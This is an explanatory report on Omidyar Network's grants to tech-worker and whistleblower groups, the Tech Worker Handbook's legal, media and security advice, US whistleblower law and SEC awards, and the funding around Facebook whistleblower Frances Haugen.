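# Omidyar Network's support for tech workers and whistleblowers, including the Tech Worker Handbook

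## What did Omidyar Network fund for tech workers, and why?

Omidyar Network is a philanthropic investment firm that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up in 2004. From 2018 it funded groups that help tech workers organize, get advice and challenge their employers. It also paid for the Tech Worker Handbook, a free guide published in October 2021 for people deciding whether to speak out.

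Omidyar Network has two arms, a charitable foundation called Omidyar Network Fund and a limited liability company (LLC). The foundation must list its grants in a yearly tax return. The LLC files no such list, though the firm has voluntarily published some of its advocacy grants. According to Omidyar Network's *Who We Are*, the LLC can invest in startups and in "501(c)(4)" groups, nonprofits that US tax law allows to lobby much more than a charity may. Beth Kanter, writing as the firm's communications chief, said Omidyar Network had pioneered pairing a foundation with an LLC.

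Omidyar Network and Luminate, which later supported the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, both belong to The Omidyar Group, an umbrella for the organizations the couple founded. They are separate organizations. InfluenceWatch, a donor-tracking website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists Luminate as one of six organizations that Omidyar Network spun off between 2018 and 2020. By the end of 2018, the Luminate Foundation had its own accounts and its own purpose, advancing governance and citizen engagement. Omidyar Network has still funded Luminate's work since then, approving $7.5 million in March 2023 for Reset, a Luminate project.

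A tech worker is anyone who works for a technology company, directly or through a contractor, whatever their role, from engineer to warehouse picker. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to managers, a regulator, lawmakers or the press. Many tech workers have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to share information their employer treats as confidential, or a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticize their employer, even truthfully. Retaliation is punishment for speaking out, such as dismissal, demotion or legal threats. The law protects workers from retaliation only if they make a protected disclosure. Whether a report qualifies usually depends on what it concerns and who receives it, so a worker who can safely give a document to a regulator may lose their job for giving it to a newspaper.

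### From companies to their workers

Omidyar Network's early work on responsible technology was aimed at the companies themselves. In 2018 its Tech and Society Solutions Lab and the Institute for the Future, a think tank in Palo Alto, produced a free guidebook called the Ethical OS. *Silicon Valley Writes a Playbook to Help Avert Ethical Disasters* (Pardes, 2018) explained that companies were meant to imagine how their products might change people's lives, then adjust them early enough to do less damage.

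Omidyar Network designed the second version, the Ethical Explorer Pack, for a different audience. Built In's *The Responsible Tech Movement Just Got Its Field Guide* describes a toolkit to help product managers and engineers make the business case for responsible technology. It covered eight risks: surveillance, disinformation, exclusion, algorithmic bias, addiction, data control, bad actors and outsize power. Each risk had its own card, and a blank card let teams add a concern of their own. A field guide offered workshop ideas and advice on winning support inside an organization. Engineers who used the pack still had to persuade their managers, and it gave them no new recourse if the managers refused.

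Sarah Drinkwater, the director who ran this work, set out a broader plan on June 17, 2020. Drinkwater (2020), in *Why we're investing in the rise of the responsible tech worker*, argued that market incentives had pushed the industry towards products that harm individuals, communities and democracies, and that a handful of dominant platforms had responded inadequately. Much of the change the industry needed would come from people working inside it, whether at startups or large firms. They would need five kinds of support:

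- accessible education, such as the Responsible Computer Science courses for undergraduates;
- practical tools, with the Ethical OS as the example;
- ways to push back, such as Coworker, which helps tech workers organize;
- new models and narratives, such as the Center for Humane Technology's proposal to judge a product by "time well spent";
- spaces where like-minded workers can meet, such as the Trust and Safety Professional Association, then the newest grantee.

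Eight months later the firm put the point more bluntly in a slide from Omidyar Network's *Tech Whistleblowing* (2021): "the change we seek will not come from executives but from workers". The same line opened *The Tech Worker Labor Movement* (2021), a public session the firm held that March. Drinkwater had been more careful in the earlier post, which listed support for workers alongside separate efforts to hold executives and governments to account and to promote competition through policy. The firm's spending never depended on the slogan being literally true.

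### Coworker, the Solidarity Fund and Empower Work

Coworker.org coaches and trains people who want to change something at work, many of whom have no union, and hosts their petitions. It has also helped networks of tech employees that operate independently of management. Ford Foundation's $150,000 *New Venture Fund* grant paid for this work in 2018. Omidyar Network says its own support for Coworker began that year.

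The Coworker Solidarity Fund is a legally separate 501(c)(4) that gives workers cash. The fund's *Worker Funds* traces its origin to 2019, when tech workers who had seen or suffered retaliation asked Coworker.org for a way to support one another. The pilot opened in December 2020. In 2021 the fund paid $130,000 in 50 stipends to software engineers as well as retail, warehouse and app-based workers.

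Each stipend is a one-time payment of $2,500, with no conditions on how the worker spends it. Applicants answer four short questions and, if their application moves forward, have a 30-minute call. Staff check eligibility, and a committee of current and former tech worker activists helps choose the recipients. People have used the money for legal fees, organizing materials and training. The fund also suggests buying a phone that the employer doesn't own, or paying the fees for a first unfair labor practice charge, which is a complaint to the US labor board. It says it has helped more than 300 workers across all its funds.

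Of the three grantees, only the Solidarity Fund has a grant amount shown on Omidyar Network's current grant lists. Omidyar Network approved $300,000 for the fund on December 4, 2022, enough for 120 stipends if all the money went to workers. The grant appears on the firm's list of grants to labor and economic policy groups, not on its separate list of technology grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Omidyar Network Commits $35 Million to Give Struggling Workers More Power* (2020) reported a much larger, three-year commitment to workers in all industries.

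The Coworker Solidarity Fund also lists an Omidyar Network principal, Eshanthi Ranasinghe, as its board treasurer. The fund's president is Liz Fong-Jones, a former organizer at Google, and fired or former Google employees chair the tech committee, so workers have a lot of say in who gets a stipend. But applicants would still want to know that a donor's employee sits on the board.

The expected public sources give no figure for Omidyar Network's funding of Coworker.org. Omidyar Network Fund's *Form 990-PF* (2025), its return for 2022, lists $30.4 million in grants paid, but none to Coworker.org, the Trust and Safety Professional Association or Empower Work. It does list money for the Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety. A grant to Coworker.org could also be listed under another name. The Ford Foundation, for example, paid its support through New Venture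 Fund, a charity that houses other groups' projects. InfluenceWatch's list of Omidyar Network Fund's 2020 grants shows eight payments to New Venture Fund, totaling about $4.5 million, with no purpose given. The 2022 return does give purposes for payments to New Venture Fund, and all are for other projects. Ford has disclosed a further $2.87 million for Coworker.org, covering 2020 to 2024.

Omidyar Network also funded Empower Work, which gives workers free, anonymous help from trained peer counselors by text message. Empower Work's *Announcing a new partnership with Omidyar Network* mentions conversations about "subtle gendered comments" and the ethics of product decisions, and says tech workers were the largest group among its users. Omidyar Network wanted Empower Work to reach more of them and to study whether such help could lead to more responsible product development. The announcement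 does not state the size of the grant. It also does not explain how anyone would trace a better product back to an anonymous text conversation, which makes this grant the hardest to judge by Omidyar Network's own aim.

### The Trust and Safety Professional Association

Trust and safety staff write and enforce a platform's rules on what people may post or do, dealing with problems from fraud to violent images. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *New organizations dedicated to online trust and safety* (2020) introduced the association as a nonprofit membership body for these workers worldwide. Drinkwater expected it to bring together full-time employees and contract staff, design common standards, and show employers the value of a job they had long overlooked. Omidyar Network announced its grant to the association on launch day but did not state the amount.

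Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the association's first corporate supporters. Drinkwater pointed out two safeguards, that only individuals can become members and that Omidyar Network designed its grant to bring in smaller companies that shared the association's values. The association also promised not to lobby for its corporate supporters or anyone else. Eric Goldman, a law professor and one of the association's founders, wrote in *A Pre-History of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)* that its direction would largely depend on what the individual practitioners wanted.

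These rules stop a platform from joining as a member but not from funding the association, and Drinkwater gave no figure for the platforms' share of the budget. The promise not to lobby also disadvantages workers, because it rules out campaigning for better whistleblower laws. Some of the early contact also went through management. In a post on the association's launch, Techdirt's *Trust & Safety Professional Association* (2020), the founders told staff of supporting companies that they could ask their own trust and safety leadership for more information. This is a sensible way to recruit members, but it is a poor way to reach workers who are in dispute with that leadership.

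Large companies have stayed close to the association. According to Tech Coalition's *Announcing TrustCon 2024 Keynote Panel* (2024), the keynote panel at the association's conference included managers from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Meta, along with a former director at the games company Niantic. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, supplied the panel's moderator and sponsored the track on child safety. This does not prove that any company has steered the association's standards, and research on the question is new. In *Priorities and exclusions within Trust and Safety industry standards*, Hallinan, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) compared the association's list of abuses with the published rules of 12 services. They started from the observation that little is known about how the growth of a profession shapes content moderation. It seems fair to treat the association as a professional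 body that can make content moderators better at their jobs and less alone in them, since resisting employers was always Coworker's role in the plan.

### The two-track plan for whistleblowers

On February 9, 2021, Drinkwater and a colleague, Aniyia Williams, hosted a public session on whistleblowing. It was part of The Tech We Want, the strand of Omidyar Network's technology work that backs new leaders and companies. The speaker was Ifeoma Ozoma, who had worked on public policy at Google, Facebook and Pinterest and had spoken out about race and sex discrimination. Her slides covered abuses of employees and harms to the public, such as privacy violations. They focused on the United States and civil penalties, especially the enforcement of NDAs, and did not cover criminal laws such as the Espionage Act.

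Ozoma proposed two tracks. The first, which became the Tech Worker Handbook, was a set of guides on finding a lawyer, dealing with reporters and protecting one's data and physical safety, with first-hand accounts from earlier whistleblowers. Unions, worker groups and informal online gatherings would all distribute the guides, so that having a copy would not identify anyone as a likely leaker. Ozoma also wanted every source of funding disclosed, because the guides would be useless to people who did not trust them.

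The second track was money for people fired or pushed out of a company for whistleblowing. Direct grants would pay for therapy, insurance premiums and copays, and COBRA, which lets dismissed workers in the US keep their employer's health plan by paying for it themselves. Other grants would go to organizations that offer therapy or run support groups. According to the slides, this track was "still being scoped out at Omidyar Network".

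There is no public sign that the relief fund ever opened. Omidyar Network's current lists of technology and worker grants, which run to early 2024, don't include it. The firm keeps earlier grants on a separate list, so a small or short-lived fund could have escaped notice.

The nearest substitute is the Coworker Solidarity Fund, which was already running when Ozoma spoke. According to its fundraising page, it offers stipends to tech workers who face retaliation, and the page mentions rent and health insurance among the costs. But applicants to the tech fund must have acted with coworkers to build collective power or press for better working conditions, so an engineer who alone reports a dangerous product to a regulator might not qualify. The fund also takes applications in rounds, reopening when donations cover at least five stipends, so workers fired between rounds have to wait to apply.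 Its website currently lists the tech fund as closed.

### What a funder can and cannot change

The best argument for backing workers is that they see test results and internal messages and know the reasons for a launch, information that regulators and journalists may get years later or not at all. But workers also rely on the company for their pay and, in the United States, often for their health insurance. Those on work visas rely on it for the right to stay in the country too.

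Outside money can help by paying for a first talk with a lawyer or a phone the company cannot search, and by putting a worker in touch with others who have the same complaint. That contact may help more than the money, since a company can dismiss one critic far more easily than the thousands who joined the Google walkout of 2018. Acting in large numbers still did not keep people safe, and retaliation led tech workers to ask for the Solidarity Fund the following year.

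Pay and health cover are harder for a donor to replace. A single payment of $2,500 is roughly a month's rent in San Francisco. It can support a warehouse worker between jobs, but it replaces very little of a senior engineer's income, and the engineer is more likely to have seen the internal research. A fund for the whole industry therefore does more to strengthen workers' bargaining power than to bring out evidence about harmful products. Ozoma's second track was meant to help with health costs, so its apparent disappearance leaves a significant gap in the plan. A donor can also pay for an immigration lawyer, but it cannot give a dismissed engineer the new sponsoring employer that their visa may require.

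A grant also doesn't release a worker from an NDA. That takes a willing employer or a change in the law, so another item on the agenda for Ozoma's session was the Silenced No More Act, a bill on speaking about workplace harassment and discrimination that Senator Connie Leyva had introduced in California the day before.

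## What does the Tech Worker Handbook offer someone thinking of speaking out?

The Tech Worker Handbook grew out of Ifeoma Ozoma's dispute with Pinterest, which she joined in July 2018. Within a year she complained that the company was paying her less than its own pay chart specified. She spent five months taking the complaint to her manager, his manager and human resources before she hired a lawyer. Then a Pinterest engineer gave her phone number and photo to an online group known for publishing people's personal details. Ozoma said Pinterest fired the engineer a week later.

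In June 2020, after leaving Pinterest, Ozoma and a colleague, Aerica Shimizu Banks, accused the company on Twitter of discrimination. Pinterest first replied that it had investigated and was "confident both employees were treated fairly", according to Bloomberg's *Pinterest Policy Officials Leave, Alleging Discrimination* (2020). About a week later, the chief executive, Ben Silbermann, apologized to staff in an email and admitted that "parts of our culture are broken", as quoted in WQCS's *Pinterest Sounds A More Contrite Tone After Black Former Employees Speak Out* (2020).

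Other people then began asking Ozoma for advice. In *How to Build a Slingshot to Take on Big Tech Goliaths* (Hendrix, 2021), she said she had received probably thousands of messages, some from doctors and government staff. Reporters wanted a guide too, because they cannot advise their own sources. Ozoma said none of the information was new, but nobody had organized it in one place.

Ozoma launched the Handbook as a website on October 6, 2021, as Axios reported in *Tech whistleblower launches site for tech whistleblowers*. Frances Haugen had identified herself as the Facebook whistleblower only days earlier, but Ozoma had been working on the Handbook for more than a year. A Creative Commons license lets anyone copy or adapt the text if they credit it and share their version on the same terms, which suited the February 2021 plan to distribute it widely.

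Different specialists wrote each of the four guides:

- **Legal:** The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the United States and Europe.
- **Media:** Ariella Steinhorn and Amber Scorah of Lioness, which helps workers take their stories to the press.
- **Security:** Matt Mitchell, a security researcher, on protecting information, and the consulting firm Elite Strategy Global on physical safety.
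- **Stories:** Whistleblowing International Network, an association of support groups, which helped tech workers write first-person accounts.

In *Welcome to the Tech Worker Handbook*, Ozoma stressed that the handbook was not a set of instructions or a call to blow the whistle. She also thanked Omidyar Network's Sarah Drinkwater and Aniyia Williams for letting her do the work "honestly and independently".

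### From first doubts to a lawyer

The legal guide, The Signals Network's *The Tech Worker Handbook*, is more than 90 pages long. It begins with 51 questions about the worker's aims, savings, health and immigration status, including whether they could accept never working in the industry again. Tom Devine, legal director of the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group, thinks anyone who gives up midway would have done better to keep quiet.

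A worksheet then helps the worker budget for three years. The sample household ends up $135,430 short because of one lawyer's bill of $192,000 for a single month, and would otherwise finish $56,570 ahead. But the sample budget includes nothing for health insurance in any year, although Ozoma lost hers. After budgeting realistically, some workers may well decide not to speak out, which The Signals Network accepts as a reasonable outcome.

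Ozoma advises seeing a lawyer as soon as possible. Mary Inman, a whistleblower lawyer who contributed to the guide, says that talking to a lawyer about private company matters never breaches an NDA, though classified government information needs more care. The right lawyer depends on the problem. For example, an employment lawyer handles discrimination or dismissal, while a specialist in award programs handles a tip to a financial regulator.

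Many of these lawyers work on contingency, which means they take a share of what the client wins and nothing if the client loses. The Signals Network puts the usual share at 30 to 33 percent in regulatory cases and 30 to 40 percent in employment cases. Contingency works only if the case could produce money. Someone reporting a danger to an agency that pays no awards must pay by the hour, agree on a flat fee or find a lawyer who will work for free.

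### Colleagues, reporters and officials

Colleagues can confirm that something is wrong, but they can also tell management. The Signals Network therefore suggests opening with a neutral question, such as whether something seems off, and contributors advise having these conversations off company property and without using company software. A union can raise the problem without naming the worker. But some unions avoid ethical disputes while bargaining over pay, and a worker who uses the union's grievance process may give up claims under whistleblower laws.

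A worker should agree on terms with a reporter before revealing anything. Journalists disagree about what "off the record" means, and nothing is off the record until the journalist agrees. The worker should also ask when the reporter will contact the company for comment, since that may be when the employer first learns of the leak. In The Tech Worker Handbook's *Media*, Steinhorn and Scorah add that reporters will want proof, because the law holds news publishers to a higher standard than platforms that host users' posts.

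The contributors disagree about how visible a whistleblower should be. Devine advises workers to "stay under the radar" at the company for as long as possible. Ozoma says that going on the record was her best protection, because any retaliation would then be public too. Both can be right at different times, since a worker who is still collecting evidence has more to lose from attention than one whose evidence is safe. But Ozoma had already left Pinterest when she posted her account, so the company could no longer fire her. Devine's advice probably deserves more weight from someone whose visa depends on their employer.

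Advice about the press is similarly split. Tyler Shultz, who helped expose the blood-testing company Theranos, says going to a reporter should not be the first step. Devine and his co-author Tarek Maassarani argue that one aggressive call from the television program *60 Minutes* can do more to stop retaliation than 100 hours of a top lawyer's time.

A member of Congress can hold hearings or press a slow regulator to act, but many offices are overwhelmed and have no set process for tips. The Signals Network recommends contacting them through an experienced support group. For regulators, it suggests checking how often the agency has acted against the industry, then sending a summary of no more than two pages with only the most important documents.

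The guide's comparison of official routes leaves out the federal agencies that handle discrimination, workplace safety and union rights, which is a serious gap. It covers financial, tax and car-safety regulators, among others, but the discrimination and workplace-safety agencies appear only in a list of websites near the end. None of the agency routes it compares would fit Ozoma's own complaint or a warehouse worker's injury, though she meant the Handbook for warehouse staff as much as for engineers. The guide discloses that several of the contributing lawyers work at two firms that represent whistleblowers seeking awards, which may partly explain the gap.

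### When an NDA binds

Suppose an employee discovers that her company told investors a product worked when internal tests showed it did not. Even if her NDA covers the test results, she can still give them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of investment markets. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from contacting its staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

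Many contracts don't follow the rule. *'It's concerning'* (Willmer and Weinstein, 2023) counted 17 SEC enforcement actions since 2015 and found at least a dozen companies whose recent agreements made no exception for reports to the agency. Most agreements at the video game company Activision Blizzard did have an exception, but the company also required departing staff to notify it before answering an agency's request for information. The SEC concluded that this broke the rule. Penalties have been small. The security company Brink's, for example, paid $400,000.

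Even an unenforceable clause can frighten people. Thomas Le Bonniec, who contributed to the stories guide, listened to recordings from Apple's voice assistant Siri while working for a subcontractor. His NDA threatened unspecified damages, and he told Willmer and Weinstein that he feared being broke for the rest of his life. He went public anyway, and Apple changed how Siri handled privacy.

The Signals Network claims that NDAs do not bind workers if the information relates to a crime or is "manifestly in the public interest", which goes much further than the SEC rule. US law has no such general exception. Courts can refuse to enforce a contract that conflicts with public policy, but they decide case by case, often after the worker has paid for a defense. Specific laws offer more dependable protection. For example, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives workers immunity for disclosing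 a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. That immunity does not cover sending the secret to a newspaper.

The guide contradicts itself on this point. In its comparison of routes, it answers "Usually yes" to whether giving information to the media breaches an NDA. That answer is safer for workers to rely on, because anyone who trusted the broader claim could send the test results to a reporter and then be sued.

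### What an SEC award could be worth

The SEC pays awards for original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the formula, which is 10 to 30 percent of the money the agency collects. If the company in the example pays a $20 million penalty and the employee is the only person to qualify, the sums look like this:

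| Award rate | Award | Left after a 30% lawyer's fee | Left after a 33% lawyer's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 million | $1.4 million | $1.34 million |
| 30% | $6 million | $4.2 million | $4.02 million |

She would keep between $1.34 million and $4.2 million before tax and any other legal expenses. She could not assume the top rate, because the SEC presumes a 30 percent award only when it expects the maximum award to be $5 million or less, and here the maximum is $6 million. The SEC would weigh how important her information was and how much she helped, and it could reduce the award if she had waited too long or taken part in the deception. She would be paid only if the SEC collected the money. In one 2025 case it granted an award but paid nothing because it had not yet collected anything.

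The process usually takes 3 to 10 years, according to The Signals Network. Preparing the tip can take from two weeks to several months, and an interview with SEC lawyers may follow within four months or never happen. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind the award program, protects people from retaliation only if they have already reported to the SEC. A worker who needs that protection quickly can have a lawyer file a short "placeholder" tip.

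Awards are also rare. The guide quotes Devine and Maassarani comparing the odds to winning the lottery. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips, some 12,000 of them from two people. Most people who send a tip never receive a decision on an award. Among those who received a final decision that year, 48 were granted awards and 275 were refused, a success rate of about one in seven.

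The guide's yearly figures stop at 2020, when 39 people received $175 million. Payments have varied widely since then. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* gives totals of $600 million for 2023, $255 million for 2024 and $60 million for 2025. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports a partial recovery, to more than $158 million for 65 awards.

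Future awards depend on new cases, which have become rarer for employees of listed companies. SEC actions against public companies fell 71 percent in fiscal year 2026, according to *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026). The SEC (2026) reported $343 million in civil penalties for the year, so the $20 million penalty in the example would have been almost 6 percent of the total.

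### Collecting evidence

A worker may want to start with the last part of the legal guide, which covers evidence, because an employer can cut off access to its systems at any time. Ozoma recommends keeping a timeline from the day of hiring. Leah Judge, a whistleblower lawyer, advises photographing emails with a personal phone instead of forwarding them to a private account. Inman warns workers to take only relevant documents that they can already access for their job. One of her clients got into trouble for downloading an entire database, and another faced criminal charges for stealing a boss's password.

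Some other tips are harder to defend. Tim Schwartz, who wrote a book on anonymous whistleblowing, suggests viewing documents through a shared account, or finding a legitimate reason to send a document to more colleagues so that more people could have leaked it. He admits that a shared account may pass blame to others. Elsewhere in the guide, Devine and Maassarani tell whistleblowers to protect their coworkers.

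### What has aged, and who has used it

Much of the Handbook's legal guide still describes the law of 2021, although Ozoma called the Handbook a "living document". The guide presents the Treasury's award program for money-laundering tips as new, with no minimum award, but Congress set a minimum of 10 percent in 2022. It also says the car-safety regulator's program has no rules, but the agency issued them in 2024. The guide cites a House of Representatives rule from 2021–22 that protects whistleblowers' identities, but each new House adopts its own rules, so readers need to check the current ones. The advice on choosing a lawyer and dealing with reporters is less dated.

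There is little evidence of how many people have used the Handbook. The thousands of messages Ozoma received show demand for advice, but many came before the launch. No visitor figures seem to be public, and no known whistleblower appears to have credited the Handbook with a decision to speak out or stay silent. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a guide for people who fear exposure should not track its readers. The support groups that wrote it could still run an anonymous survey to find out whether it helps.

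### The Silenced No More Act

While preparing the Handbook, Ozoma was trying to change California law. The state already restricted secrecy in settlements over sexual harassment and sex discrimination, but not over the racism she had also reported. The Silenced No More Act, which took effect on January 1, 2022, extended those restrictions to harassment and discrimination based on race, age, disability and other characteristics that state law protects.

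Under the act, California employers cannot make a job, raise or bonus conditional on workers giving up the right to discuss unlawful acts in the workplace. A severance agreement can include a non-disparagement clause only if it also says that the worker may discuss such acts. If a worker has filed a harassment or discrimination claim in court or with a government agency, a settlement can keep the amount secret but generally not the facts.

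The act still lets companies protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace. So it may not protect someone who exposes harm to customers or investors, and it does not cover dangers that break no law. A worker who settles a complaint made only inside the company may still have to keep quiet about the facts. The wider settlement rules do not apply to agreements from before 2022. Ozoma's tweet that 40 million people, roughly the state's population, "no longer have to stay silent" was therefore an overstatement.

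To reach workers outside California, Ozoma turned to shareholders, who have a financial interest in hearing about wrongdoing. Her consulting firm, Earthseed, worked with the investment firm Whistle Stop Capital and Open MIC, a nonprofit that organizes investors on technology issues. They asked companies to extend the act's protections to employees worldwide. By November 2021 Expensify and Twilio had agreed, Ozoma told Hendrix. Apple had refused, so the campaign filed a shareholder resolution, which won about half the votes at the company's annual meeting in March 2022. A voluntary policy can protect workers in countries without such a law, but the company can withdraw it.

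Omidyar Network funded the Handbook, but the public record does not show that it funded the law or the shareholder campaign. The Handbook's *Contributors* page names the firm only as a funder of the Handbook, and lists the law's co-sponsors as Earthseed, the California Employment Lawyers Association and Equal Rights Advocates. The firm gave the bill some publicity at its February 2021 session, but Ozoma complained to Hendrix that most of the organizations she had approached among those prominent in the Facebook revelations were not interested in supporting it.

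### The UK and Ireland guides

The Signals Network later produced guides for other countries. In *Launch of The Tech Worker Handbook*, it announced a partnership with Amnesty International to create more legal resources. Its later UK and Ireland editions had funding from Luminate, according to the network's *Tech Whistleblowing Guides*. Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, worked on the UK edition, and Lauren Kierans, a barrister and law lecturer, worked on the Irish one. National editions matter because NDA rules differ so much between countries. UK law cancels any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, while US workers have to find out which law covers their particular report.

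## How did Omidyar's organizations support Frances Haugen, and what did it change?

In December 2020, ten months before the Tech Worker Handbook came out, Frances Haugen decided to expose Facebook. She told senators in *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021) that she had joined the company in 2019 because someone close to her had become radicalized online. She worked there as a product manager on misinformation. According to TIME's *Inside Frances Haugen's Decision to Take on Facebook*, she finally decided to act when Facebook broke up her former team, Civic Integrity. Facebook says it only spread the team's members across the company to give them more influence.

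Haugen found her evidence on Workplace, Facebook's internal forum. She looked up colleagues she admired, many of whom had quit in frustration, and collected their slide decks, research briefs and policy proposals. She photographed the material with her phone, a method that one of the Handbook's lawyers also recommends. The main events followed in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | Haugen decides to blow the whistle |
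| By May 2021 | She copies documents and leaves Facebook |
| Late summer 2021 | She starts giving documents to the SEC and Congress |
| September 2021 | The Wall Street Journal publishes the "Facebook Files" |
| October 3 | She reveals her name on *60 Minutes* |
| October 5 | She testifies to the US Senate |
| October 20 | Politico reports Omidyar's support, and Omidyar Network publishes a statement |
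| October 25 | She gives evidence in London as more news outlets publish the "Facebook Papers" |
| November 8 | She speaks at the European Parliament in Brussels |

Haugen was in touch with Journal reporter Jeff Horwitz well before she went to the SEC. In a conversation described in Hendrix's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (2022), she dated their first contact to the breakup of her old team. Whistleblower Aid, the nonprofit that later represented her, was recommending a different order. In March 2021, its John Tye joined Ifeoma Ozoma for a public session on speaking out. AI Now Institute's *How Tech Workers Can Blow the Whistle* (2021) promised reasons to go first to the SEC, then to Congress, and only then to journalists.

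### What she claimed and how Facebook replied

Haugen's main claim was that Facebook knew from its own research that its products did harm, and chose growth anyway. The documents included research showing that Instagram harmed many teenage girls. She put much of the blame on engagement-based ranking, the system that orders the posts in a user's feed. She argued that a system that rewards reactions will spread the most extreme posts, because it is easier to inspire hate than compassion.

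She also said that Facebook neglected users outside the United States. In 2020 the company spent 3.2 million hours tackling misinformation, but only 13 percent of that time went to content from other countries, where most of its users live. In Ethiopia, she said, Facebook brought in safety measures only after people were already dying.

Facebook first defended itself by pointing to Haugen's lack of seniority. Vice's *Facebook Is Trying to Delegitimize and Discredit Frances Haugen* quotes a company statement that she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives. It added that she had told senators more than six times that she did not work on the subject in question. Samidh Chakrabarti, who had founded the Civic Integrity team, replied by pointing to his own much longer record at Facebook and said her proposals deserved debate. Her rank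 matters for claims about how executives reached a decision, but much less for research findings that other employees had written down.

Facebook also disputed Haugen's conclusions. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, the company said that it changed its ranking system in 2018 to encourage conversations between friends and family, and that polarization in the United States had older and deeper causes. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that several of the claims "don't make any sense". Facebook told TIME that it spent $5 billion a year on safety. The company did agree with Haugen that Congress should set rules for the internet, the BBC reported.

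### Who paid for what

Luminate, which is separate from Omidyar Network, gave the most direct help. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that Luminate said it would help cover the "travel, logistics and communications costs of Frances' team". Luminate also helped arrange her meetings with senior officials in Europe. The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower*, summarizing Politico's findings, described Luminate as overseeing her press and government relations there. None of these accounts states how much money Luminate provided.

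Some of the help came through Reset, the technology policy group that Luminate funds. Evans reported that Luminate gave Reset as much as $10 million a year. Reset's director, Ben Scott, had advised Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign on technology. According to Evans, Scott told Politico that Haugen wanted to speak to European lawmakers and "we know who she should talk to". Those introductions may have helped her more than the plane tickets, since a former product manager would not normally know which members of a foreign parliament were drafting its technology laws.

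Whistleblower Aid represented Haugen for free. Politico reported that Omidyar had given the group $150,000 in 2020, but later accounts differed on which of his organizations had paid. Newser's *Frances Haugen's Fight Has a Billionaire Backer* credited Luminate, while Fast Company South Africa referred only to Omidyar's "foundation".

The most likely source is Democracy Fund, which started inside Omidyar Network and became a separate organization in 2014, according to InfluenceWatch's *Democracy Fund Voice*. Democracy Fund's *Grants Database* lists $300,000 for Whistleblower Aid from December 2020 to November 2022, an average of $150,000 a year. The match is good but does not prove that Politico meant this grant. The money was for general operating costs, not for any one client. InfluenceWatch's *Whistleblower Aid* puts the nonprofit's 2020 revenue at about $2.46 million, so $150,000 would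 have been roughly 6 percent of it. Democracy Fund has since made three more grants of $200,000 each, the latest running to November 2025.

In the United States, Haugen's spokesman was Bill Burton, a former aide to President Obama. The New York Times reported that donors, including nonprofits that Omidyar backs, were paying the public relations firm Burton had founded. The firm helped manage the release of the documents to a group of US news outlets. Omidyar's money therefore supported her publicity at home as well as her trip to Europe. Burton also ran public affairs for the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that receives money from Omidyar and had Haugen on its podcast that October. This is weaker evidence of support for Haugen, because funding the center is not the same as funding Burton's other work.

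Haugen also had her own money. She told the Times that she was fine "for the foreseeable future" because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time. She said she needed help from the Omidyar-backed groups only for travel and similar expenses. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who later represented OpenAI employees, gave her some legal and communications help for free.

### What came before she went public

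Luminate says it began working with Haugen only after she went public. A source similarly told Politico that Omidyar and his organizations had offered her money for future work after she revealed her name. Evans, citing Politico, says Scott began working with her shortly before the Senate hearing. She had revealed her name only two days before that hearing, so this could be consistent with Luminate's account, but Scott may also have started before she revealed her name.

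Either way, she had decided to act about ten months earlier and had copied the documents by May. There is no evidence that Omidyar or any of his organizations prompted her to do either. Whistleblower Aid had already received general funding, however. Democracy Fund Voice, the fund's lobbying arm, gave it $200,000 in 2019, according to InfluenceWatch. Such funding helps a legal nonprofit stay open for people like Haugen, even if the donor doesn't know about them. Whistleblower Aid could probably have taken her case without Omidyar's support, since about 94 percent of its 2020 revenue came from other sources.

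### The argument over a billionaire's money

Glenn Greenwald, a journalist who co-founded The Intercept with Omidyar's money, saw the campaign as an attempt to control political speech online. In *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal*, Greenwald (2021) argued that Omidyar was a committed opponent of Donald Trump and that a main funder's views will always dominate a project. He acknowledged that in eight years Omidyar had never, to his knowledge, interfered with The Intercept's journalism. He said the pressure was indirect, because senior editors earned far more there than they could elsewhere and so avoided anything that might displease the one man funding it.

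Greenwald is right about Omidyar's politics. A tax schedule on ProPublica, apparently from Democracy Fund Voice, lists $2.05 million for Defending Democracy Together, a group of anti-Trump conservatives, as well as the $200,000 for Whistleblower Aid. But his account of how money shapes a project fits Haugen poorly. She had no Omidyar salary to lose, and she had formed her views of Facebook while working there. She also disagreed with Omidyar Network on the important question of antitrust. In 2020 the firm published a 39-page "roadmap" for an antitrust case against Facebook, but Haugen told the U.S. Senate that she opposed breaking the company up. Greenwald's argument applies better to the publicists and lobbyists around her, whose work did depend on donors.

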